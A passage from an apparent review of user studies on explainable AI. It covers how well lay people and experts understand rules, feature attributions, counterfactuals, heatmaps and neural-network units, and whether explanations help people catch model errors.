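The researchers then built a computer model of a reader who chooses among these strategies, and fitted it to the answers of the 340 participants. In this model, judging by eye worked better than arithmetic for wine (73.3% against 48.1%), where the numbers were large, but worse for mushrooms (52.8% against 62.7%). By the model's estimate, people repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their attempts to reverse a decision with rules, and this was the least successful strategy. Nobody asked the participants how they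 had decided, so these figures are inferred from their answers and depend on the model being right.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A person can read every number in a feature attribution correctly and still misunderstand it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. An ICE plot shows how the prediction for one person would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

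For each explanation, the interviewers asked which features had mattered most, whether a particular feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions. The participants answered correctly when the information was there, but when it was missing they rarely noticed. They made three mistakes in particular:

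- *Feature attribution.* Four of the nine thought that a feature with a negative contribution must be too low, so that increasing it would help. This happens to be true of the balance in the bank's formula. But if a bank marked applicants down for having nine credit cards, the contribution would also be negative, and a tenth card would make things worse.
- *Counterfactual.* Seven thought that the features in the suggested change had mattered most to the original score. The loan applicant could have succeeded with an income of $90,000, yet her income had taken only 0.05 off her score and her balance 0.24.
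- *ICE plot.* All nine judged a feature's importance from the steepness or shape of its curve. In the bank's formula, the line for the balance is equally steep for everyone, but for an applicant with exactly the average $16,000 the balance adds nothing to the score and takes nothing away.

Seeing the right explanation did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the interviewers showed all three explanations side by side, participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. Participants then asked questions of a chatbot, which responded with whichever explanation contained the answer. One participant read a feature attribution from the chatbot and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

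Xuan and colleagues concluded that people need to hear why their inference was wrong as well as what the right answer is. Their chatbot, Explanation Navigator, first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and offers one that can.

An online study tested the Navigator with 316 people in six groups of 51 to 54. Three groups saw feature attributions and three saw ICE plots. Some people had only the explanation and a short note on its meaning, some also had a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and the rest had the full Navigator. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The correct answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

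| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot pointing out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE plots, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, most people answered questions that had no answer. The full Navigator more than doubled the proportion who recognised such questions, and it did significantly better than only pointing out the limits. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, including by 13.4 points for ICE plots with the full Navigator. They would have fallen if people had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. After the guided conversation, people still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

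Xuan and colleagues gave the chatbots a list of the mistakes from their interviews, then tested people for the same kinds of mistake. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and no comparison group had an ordinary chatbot. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra time and attention. The test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether people would remember the limits a week later.

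Participants typed 11 or 12 questions on average during the conversations. By the researchers' automated count, 77.5% of these questions asked for information that the explanation on the screen didn't give. When participants were shown feature attributions, the most common questions of this kind were about what the applicant could do to change the outcome.

### "If" and "because"

A counterfactual does answer that question, and people tend to like counterfactuals, but it is less clear whether they learn more from them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which name a cause of the decision. The 127 participants, recruited through Prolific, tested an app that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, body weight, sex, how long they had been drinking, and whether they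 had eaten.

In the first 40 cases, participants guessed the app's decision and then saw the right answer. One group also read a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the decision in 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction and trust on two scales from Hoffman and colleagues. The accuracy figures cover all 80 cases.

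| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted significantly better than people who read no explanation (p = 0.003), but they gave only about four more correct answers out of 80. They did not predict significantly better than people who read causal explanations, though they were clearly more satisfied and trusted the app more. Neither rating was significantly higher than in the group without explanations, so the gap may come more from causal explanations lowering satisfaction and trust than from counterfactuals raising them. Warren and colleagues point out that the causal sentence only repeated a value already on the screen, while the counterfactual added a new one.

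The type of feature affected people's predictions more than the explanation did. People predicted better when the researchers drew their attention to sex or to a full or empty stomach than to units of alcohol, weight or drinking time. Whichever explanation they had read, they also improved with practice on sex and stomach but not on the other three features. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, since the cases included 60 different drinking times but only two states of the stomach. If so, a counterfactual about a bank balance would also be harder to predict from, because a balance can take many values.

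In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) asked people to rate each explanation as they read it, which drew their attention to it. The first experiment had 177 participants and used the alcohol app or a similar one about the safety of chemicals. After rating the explanations of 16 cases, participants predicted the app's decision in 16 more. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations (p < 0.001) but predicted no better after reading them (p = 0.71). These counterfactuals were vaguer than the earlier ones, with phrases such as "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", so readers could learn less from them about where the limit was.

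In a second experiment, 173 other people imagined that each new case described them and said whether they would be willing to drive or to handle the chemical. Their choices agreed with the app more often if they had read counterfactuals (p = 0.03). But counterfactuals led to better choices in only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did in six. Counterfactuals were better when the app's verdict was "safe", and causal explanations were better when it was "unsafe".

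Celar and Byrne think that people respond strongly to any mention of the bad outcome. If Elliot was under the limit, the counterfactual is that he would have been over it on an empty stomach. If Jarred was over the limit, only the causal explanation includes the bad outcome. This matters for lending because a refused applicant has had the bad outcome and reads a counterfactual about the good one. The causal wording worked better in such cases.

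Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* cites work by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably make people more confident. It also cites a study in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve predictions.

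### One target or a range

An interval counterfactual gives the applicant a range for each feature instead of a single target. For example, she would have received the loan with a balance between $16,000 and $30,000 and an income between $45,000 and $60,000. Every combination within those ranges qualifies for the loan under the bank's formula, so she could still rely on the advice if her income fell a little.

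In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such ranges on 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. Different groups saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. In the first part, participants saw the model's predicted price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the group with intervals came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. In the second part, participants had to say what the model would predict without seeing its prediction or an explanation, and the groups did not differ significantly.

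The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not establish that intervals are superior, although Röber and colleagues write that they do. The estimated benefit was 0.164 for intervals, which was significant, and 0.123 for single counterfactuals, which was not (p = 0.079).

It is also doubtful that the first part measured understanding, because a participant could do well by staying close to the predicted price on the screen. In a third part, the group with intervals let the model decide more often than the group without explanations, and people generally made smaller errors when they followed the model. The intervals may therefore only have persuaded people to use a good prediction. The second part is the better test of comprehension, and no explanation helped there.

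### Similar cases

In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), as Warren and colleagues describe it, a simulated app recommended insulin doses for people with diabetes. Some participants saw rules that explained why the app had recommended one dose rather than another, some saw past cases chosen for the same purpose, and others saw no explanation. The rules helped participants identify the feature that had decided the recommendation, and participants who saw them felt that they understood the app better. Neither the rules nor the past cases helped participants predict what the app would recommend next.

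The examples may have failed because a single case doesn't isolate the reason for a decision. The loan applicant would learn more from two cases that differed in only one feature and had opposite outcomes. Such a pair would amount to a counterfactual about a real person.

Other experiments are only slightly more encouraging. Seeing similar cases may have helped participants in Hase and Bansal's study answer counterfactual questions. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, however, photographs of similar meals were no better than lists of ingredients at helping participants predict the AI's mistakes.

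### Heatmaps

Heatmaps are feature attributions for pictures. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran experiments with 1,150 people to find out when heatmaps help users predict an image classifier's decisions. Participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions with their heatmaps, then predicted what it would decide about new pictures.

The researchers tested heatmaps in three situations. One classifier told huskies from wolves but relied on the background of the photograph. Another identified plants from their leaves, using details that most people wouldn't know to look for. Some kinds of heatmap improved people's predictions in both cases. The third classifier worked on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and none of the heatmaps helped people learn to anticipate its mistakes.

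A heatmap marks part of an image, and the reader has to work out what in that part affected the classification. The answer is obvious if the heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf. But if it highlights an animal's fur, the classifier might be responding to the fur's colour, its texture or the shape of the body underneath, and the reader would need a different picture to find out which.

In *See What I Mean?*, 455 people looked at 16 pictures with heatmaps and judged whether the classifier had been right. Their answers were barely better than guessing, yet they reported an average confidence of 73%. The study used three methods of producing heatmaps and three colour schemes, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the colour schemes. Most participants claimed some experience with explainable AI, so they were not all lay users. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have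 been at fault, or that the heatmaps may not have been faithful. The study had no group that saw the pictures alone, so its results can't show whether the heatmaps helped, harmed or made no difference.

### Parts of a neural network

Some researchers try to explain the units inside a neural network rather than the model's outputs. Each unit produces a number, called its activation, in response to an input. Researchers commonly explain a unit by collecting the pictures that activate it most. If these all contain dog snouts, the unit presumably has something to do with dog snouts.

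Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether example pictures help people understand a network's units. For each unit, participants saw some pictures that activated it strongly and some that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine networks. Units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more pictures, were no easier to understand. None of the newer networks had units that were easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

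The kind of picture also matters. In a smaller experiment of the same design, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary photographs with synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. The researchers were testing the synthetic images and had intended the photographs only as a baseline.

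These scores are much higher than those for other explanations, but the task is also easier. One of the two new pictures activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, so a participant needs only a rough idea of what the unit responds to. She may have no idea how it responds to the great majority of pictures, which fall in between. She also can't predict much about the network's decision from what one unit does, because the decision depends on thousands of units together.

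Many units respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the units' activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, hoping that each feature will correspond to a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored features by how alike the pictures that activate them are, and used a large study of people's judgements to check that the score matched human perception. By this score, the autoencoder's features were more uniform than the original units. Pictures that look alike should make a feature easier to name, but the score doesn't measure whether a person could then predict when the feature will be active. That needs a test like Zimmermann and colleagues'.

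### Comparing the forms

The forms of explanation can't be ranked by their scores (92% for photographs of internal units, 79% for rules and 64% for counterfactuals) because the scores come from different tasks. Rawshan and colleagues' participants had the rules in front of them, while Warren and colleagues' participants gave half of their answers after the explanations had been removed. Xuan and colleagues tested whether people recognised what an explanation left out, which most experimenters don't ask about. Röber and colleagues measured errors in a price, which can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

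The difficulty of the cases also differs between experiments. Celar and Byrne used only cases of people whose blood alcohol was close to the legal limit, where even a participant who understood the app well would make mistakes. Cases drawn at random from all drinkers would have produced higher scores with the same explanations. Only comparisons within an experiment, where everyone answers the same questions about the same cases, can show that one form of explanation is better than another. Few experiments have compared more than two or three forms.

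The table below therefore describes each form separately and does not rank them. The last column describes how well the experiments support the entries before it.

| Form | What people could do with it | Typical misreading | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Predict outputs with the rules in view; much less from memory | Treating a rule's threshold as the point where the model's decision changes | Moderate: one large experiment without a control group; earlier comparisons disagree |
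| Feature weights or attributions | Identify the features that mattered and whether they raised or lowered the score | Assuming that a feature with a negative contribution should be increased | Good for the misreading; weak for any gain in prediction |
| Plots of one feature (ICE) | See how changing a feature would affect one person's score | Taking a steep curve to mean an important feature | Moderate: interviews and one experiment with the same result |
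| Counterfactuals | Predict slightly better than with no explanation in some experiments, no better in others | Taking the features in the suggested change to be the most important ones | Good that any gain is small; weak for the misreading, which comes from nine interviews |
| Causal statements | Predict about as well as with counterfactuals | Not tested | Moderate: two similar experiments |
| Similar cases | Little or no better prediction | Not tested; perhaps picking the wrong resemblance | Weak: few experiments, with small or no gains |
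| Heatmaps | Predict a classifier in some situations, such as when it relies on the background | Feeling confident in answers that are close to guesses | Moderate for prediction; weak for the misreading |
| Pictures that activate an internal unit | Tell which of two very different pictures activates it more | Not tested; perhaps assuming that the unit responds to nothing else | Strong for extreme cases; weak for ordinary ones and for sparse-autoencoder features |

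## How much depends on what the reader already knows?

Most people in the experiments on rules, weights and counterfactuals were lay users. If interpretability depends on the recipient, a doctor or an engineer could perform quite differently with the same explanations. The direct test is to give the same explanation to different kinds of reader, but researchers can't randomly assign clinical experience the way they can assign who sees a decision tree. Doctors and crowd workers also differ in age, income and patience, so a gap between their scores might not come from medical knowledge.

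"Expert" is a vague word because a reader may know the model's subject area, how machine learning works, or how to read numbers and graphs, and few people know all three. For example, a dermatologist who can recognise a melanoma may never have heard of SHAP.

### Knowledge of the subject

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students how understandable they found various models. Some models classified labour contracts as acceptable or unacceptable, using features such as pay and holidays. Others predicted whether a person should wear hard contact lenses, soft ones or none, using features such as how many tears their eyes produce. The students found larger models more understandable for labour contracts and smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses.

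Perhaps the students already had some idea of what makes a job good, so an extra condition about holidays fit into that idea, while one about tears was just more to read. But Allahyari and Lavesson varied the topic rather than the readers, and two topics are too few to show that familiarity was the cause. The data on contracts also have 16 features and the data on lenses only four, so a small model may leave out much more about a contract.

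The doctors in a study by Igor Kononenko (1993) rejected decision trees for diagnosis because they found the trees too short. A tree may reach its answer after three questions and ignore everything else a doctor has recorded about the patient. The doctors preferred a display from a naive Bayes model, which gave a weight to every feature of the patient and separated those that favoured a diagnosis from those that counted against it.

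Both studies recorded opinions without testing whether the students or doctors could apply the models they preferred. The doctors might have made fewer mistakes with the trees. Nobody tested whether the crowd workers could apply the longer rules they preferred about mushrooms and cities, either.

Subject knowledge probably affects performance too. Muggleton and colleagues' students did better when the grandparent rule was about families (about 6.1 correct answers out of seven) than when it was disguised as chemistry (5.2 at most). The two experiments differed in other ways, but the logic of the rule was the same. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, describes how Wang and Yin compared a task people know something about, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with one they know little about, predicting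 which trees cover a piece of land. Wang and Yin found that many explanations brought none of the benefits they tested for when people knew little about the subject.

### The public, medical students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave the same four kinds of help to 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Everyone saw photographs of skin with an AI's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heatmap, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease themselves, and the table counts only their first answer.

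| | Public | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Correct with the AI | 75.8% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy of the AI itself | 83.3% | about 79% |
| Gain with the prediction alone | 4.8 points | 25.8 points |
| Gain with a written explanation | 7.7 points | 17.7 points |

Lay people gained the most from the written explanations and doctors the least. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. The experiment did not test this interpretation directly. It also did not establish that written explanations held the doctors back, because the difference of 8.1 points between the two kinds of help had a 95% range from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better (p = 0.27).

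The two groups also reacted differently to the AI's mistakes. When it was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the written explanation, but the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so a wrong prediction could not lower their accuracy much. They also often rejected correct advice. Although the AI was right in about 79% of cases, they put the right disease first in only 33%, so they may have resisted its wrong predictions because they distrusted its predictions in general.

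Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same cases as the doctors. They called a participant who was right only when the AI was right deferential, and found more such people among the students than among the doctors (p = 0.037). But this label also applies to people who know little. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would misdiagnose both of two cases the AI got wrong with a probability of 0.885² = 0.78, and could then count as deferential. The students probably knew less about skin diseases, so more of them would have been labeled deferential even if they trusted the AI no more than the doctors did.

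In other studies, medical training and experience made less difference. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false diagnoses from an AI. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested 28 clinicians whose work involved diagnosing breast cancer. More explanation did not always make them more accurate, and their performance did not depend on their experience.

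In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Their improvement barely correlated with their experience (−0.08). With 61 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.32 and 0.18, so less experienced dermatologists may still have benefited moderately more. Because all the participants were dermatologists, the study can't show how a family doctor or a patient would have done.

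### Knowledge of machine learning

Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools intended for people like them: SHAP, and a program that draws the curves of a generalized additive model. They watched 11 data scientists look for common problems in a model and its data, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One participant noticed that being exactly 38 raised a person's predicted income more than any other age, and accepted this because the chart showed it, though he could not say why it was so. The researchers had created this effect by replacing some people's ages with the average.

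The study shows that people trained in machine learning can fail to understand an explanation, even one made for data scientists. It had no lay group for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the data scientists' training helped them.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo et al., 2026) compared 10 machine learning experts with 10 novices. All used DashAI, a no-code program for building models, to produce and interpret three explanations: SHAP, a ranking of features by how much worse the model predicted when the program shuffled their values, and a plot of how the prediction changed with a single feature. At least 80% of participants completed each task. Novices rated the explanations more highly on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.082), and experts more often found them incomplete. The success rates combine both groups,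 so we can't tell whether the novices understood the explanations better or worse than the experts did. The survey of experiments with users mentions a study that found AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

Researchers can't assign people experience in data science, but they can teach only some participants how to read an explanation. Xuan and colleagues did roughly this with a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. Its users recognised more than twice as many unanswerable questions as people without a chatbot, a larger gap than most differences between forms of explanation. However, they also spent longer on the study.

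### Knowledge of numbers and graphs

Szymanski and colleagues (2021) explained the same kind of prediction with pictures and with text, and compared lay users with experts. The lay users preferred the pictures but understood the text significantly better. In a second round, they understood explanations that combined both formats better than pictures alone, and the combined explanations were no harder to use.

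Text doesn't remove the need to understand numbers, as an example from Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, makes clear. They tested explanations of a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. For a 65-year-old woman with a risk of 31.9%, one explanation gave these contributions, in percentage points:

| Feature | Contribution |
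|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index | −2.2 |

These add up to 108 points, more than three times her whole risk. Each figure is how much her risk would fall (or rise, for the last one) if that feature alone had the value of a healthy 40-year-old. Without the difficulty swallowing, her risk would be 1.1%, and at age 40 it would be 3.2%. The features strengthen one another, so removing one also removes much of the effect of the rest. In the bank's formula, by contrast, the contributions do add up. A doctor who knows every symptom on the list could still misread these figures by expecting them to add up too.

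Rago and colleagues tested their explanation method on members of the public and medical students, who felt they understood it better than SHAP and trusted it more. When the researchers separated the formats, only the text version did better than the SHAP charts, so participants may have been responding to the text rather than the method. Lay users in Szymanski's study had preferred pictures, so neither format is a safe default. Medical training is a poor proxy for skill with charts and percentages, so researchers interested in the effect of that skill should test it separately.

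### Doctors and patients ask different questions

Sometimes two readers need different explanations because they want to know different things, even if each could understand the other's explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a patient who has caught a disease. Her doctor may want to know which medical conditions made her vulnerable, while she may want to know which of her habits exposed her to it.

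*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Their satisfaction is not evidence that they learned more, since Warren and colleagues' lay users were also more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations but predicted no better.

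Patients may also care less than doctors about having an explanation. Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians and found that 88% preferred AI that gave explanations, but they did not ask whether the physicians would give up any accuracy for them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two juries of ordinary citizens who considered this trade-off and were much less attached to explanations. The difference in questions may account for part of the gap. Doctors also have to answer for their decisions, whereas patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement.

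The people who build a system may also misjudge what clinicians want. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the AI's output in their daily work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. With only sixteen interviews, the study can't establish how common this mismatch is.

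### The expertise reversal effect

Education researchers have found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know more, a pattern they call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation, described in *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026), is that beginners need to see each step of a solution, while experts already have the steps organised in memory, so reading them again takes attention without teaching them anything.

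A proper test needs four groups: beginners and experts, each with and without the guidance. Suppose guidance raises beginners' scores from 50% to 70% and lowers experts' from 90% to 85%. This is a reversal, because guidance helps beginners but hurts experts. If experts had gained 2 points, guidance would only have been less useful to them, perhaps because they had little room to improve. Such experiments also have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

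Of the experiments with AI, the one by Paleja and colleagues (2021) came closest to showing the effect. People worked with an AI teammate in the video game Minecraft, and explanations of the teammate's behaviour helped novices but made experts perform worse. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found a trend towards lower scores with explanations, with an average of 114 for the 24 people who received them and 125 for a control group of 14 (p = 0.087). The researchers compare this with Paleja's result for experts, but a loss among experienced people is not a reversal unless novices gain. Mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups either, although the usual account predicts that redundant guidance increases it.

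Xu and colleagues' results fit the idea that readers who know more need less explanation, since the written explanations were best for the public and worst for the doctors. But the groups did different tasks, and the difference among the doctors could easily be chance. Experience made no detectable difference to how much the dermatologists gained. Experts' opinions suggest the opposite, since Kononenko's doctors and Abarca's experts asked for more detail.

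These findings may be compatible, because the effect concerns information the reader already has. A doctor already knows that irregular borders are a sign of melanoma, but she can't know how much weight a particular model gave them until someone tells her. Explanations that teach the subject should therefore become less useful as readers gain expertise, while explanations of the model itself could remain useful to everyone. This is still a guess, because none of these studies varied the two kinds of content separately.

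### From crowd workers to the people a system serves

Crowd workers and students are easy to recruit, and for some questions they are the right people to ask. Loan applicants, for example, are mostly lay users. Lage and colleagues' experiments with aliens deliberately removed subject knowledge, so they may be a fairly good guide to how an applicant handles unfamiliar rules. They are less informative about loan officers, who may recognise a familiar kind of applicant in a group of conditions that a crowd worker has to check one by one.

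Findings about preferences are the least safe to generalise. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics in which they did not expect participants to have expert knowledge, so the crowd workers' preference for longer rules can't show what a mushroom expert would find convincing. Doctors' preferences also reflect their own expectations. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, most doctors preferred explanations that highlighted the growth they were looking for in the image, but the explanations were meant to show what had influenced the model, which may have been something else.

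Failures of comprehension carry over from expert to lay readers more readily than successes do. If data scientists misread a SHAP chart, a bank has little reason to expect its customers to read it correctly. But lay users wouldn't necessarily succeed where Muggleton and colleagues' students did, because the students had taken a Prolog course. Many online samples are also more capable than they appear, because the researchers have removed the people who struggled. Rawshan and colleagues turned away nearly half of those who took their comprehension test, and a bank can't screen its applicants this way. Still, applicants may sometimes do better than crowd workers, because they have more at stake, can reread the bank's letter several times and can ask a friend for help.

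A bank can reduce the uncertainty by testing its letter on a few real applicants before sending it to everyone. Such a test can reveal a common misreading, as Xuan and colleagues' nine interviews did, but it can't measure a small difference between two explanations.

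## Do explanations help people notice a model's mistakes?

A loan officer who understands the bank's formula perfectly can predict its scores and tell any applicant what to change, but she can still miss its mistakes. Suppose an applicant is about to inherit a house, which the formula doesn't take into account. To catch the mistake, the officer has to know about the house, realise that the formula ignores it and trust her own judgement over the score.

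Researchers test whether people can notice a model's mistakes by giving them a model that is sometimes wrong. They record how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong. They need both figures because an explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will raise the first and lower the second.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

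Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran four preregistered experiments on this question with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these features or all eight, and its formula was either shown on the screen (open) or hidden (closed).

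The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers gave the eight-feature model the same weights for those two features and chose typical apartments for which the models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of ten more, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the real price themselves. The researchers measured how closely people followed the model by

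deviation = |m − u|,

where m is the model's prediction and u is the person's own estimate of the price. If the model predicts $1.2 million and she says $1.1 million, her deviation is $100,000.

As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the output of the open two-feature model. The researchers also expected people to follow this model more closely than the closed eight-feature one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5), although people said they were slightly more confident in the open model. Following it more closely would have helped on typical apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

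The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real price, but people without a model gave lower estimates on average than people with one. Those who saw an open model stayed closer to its inflated prediction than those who saw a closed one (p = 0.003).

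The other odd apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Deviation did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with an open model estimated the actual selling price less accurately than people with a closed one (p < 0.001). People without a model were more accurate than either group.

To check whether New York's high prices had caused these results, the researchers divided the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The main findings were the same. In both experiments, people judging typical apartments found the open eight-feature model the hardest to predict, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors with it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that showing people a long formula can be worse than showing them none.

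### Estimating the price first

A small deviation doesn't prove that the model influenced someone, since she may have had the same price in mind already. In the third experiment, 1,000 people therefore estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

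where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the final one. Suppose the model predicts $1.3 million. One person moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million, so her weight of advice is 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67. Another says $1.2 million both times, so hers is 0. Both end with a deviation of $100,000, but only the first person took the advice.

Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the closed eight-feature model (p = 0.205). Attributing the closed model's predictions to a human expert also had no detectable effect on weight of advice.

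This time, people with an open model corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment about as well as people with a closed one. They had already estimated its price without a formula on the screen, so they had probably noticed the odd layout.

An early trial of this experiment had shown a benefit of the simple open model. People estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction, and those with the open two-feature model made first estimates that were closer to the predictions. They had apparently learned from earlier apartments how much the model added for a bathroom or a square foot. The researchers needed first estimates that the model had not influenced, so they had to redesign the experiment.

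### Distraction or justification?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why an open model made people worse at correcting the odd price. One is information overload, in which the formula draws people's attention away from the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula guessed high. Those with a closed model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and started from a more sensible number. If anchoring was the cause, people made worse estimates because they understood the model better.

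In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without guessing its predictions first. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of them saw a message in red asking them to take this into account. Among people who did not see the message, those with the open model again stayed closer to the inflated predictions (p < 0.001), so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. The message led people to move further from those predictions and nearly removed the open model's disadvantage, which was no longer significant for the original three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.996) or for a stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.101).

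The researchers take this as support for overload. But the open model in this experiment had only two weights, which is not much information. A person who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 may notice the odd layout and still accept the high price because the formula gives her a reason for it. The message would help her too, by giving her a reason to doubt the prediction. The experiment can't show whether the formula distracts people or justifies the price to them.

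A warning could be useful either way, if someone can identify the unusual cases. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. They suggest that in practice a second model could look for such cases. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the formula until someone asks for it, but they had not compared either arrangement directly with the usual one.

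### Explanations in prose

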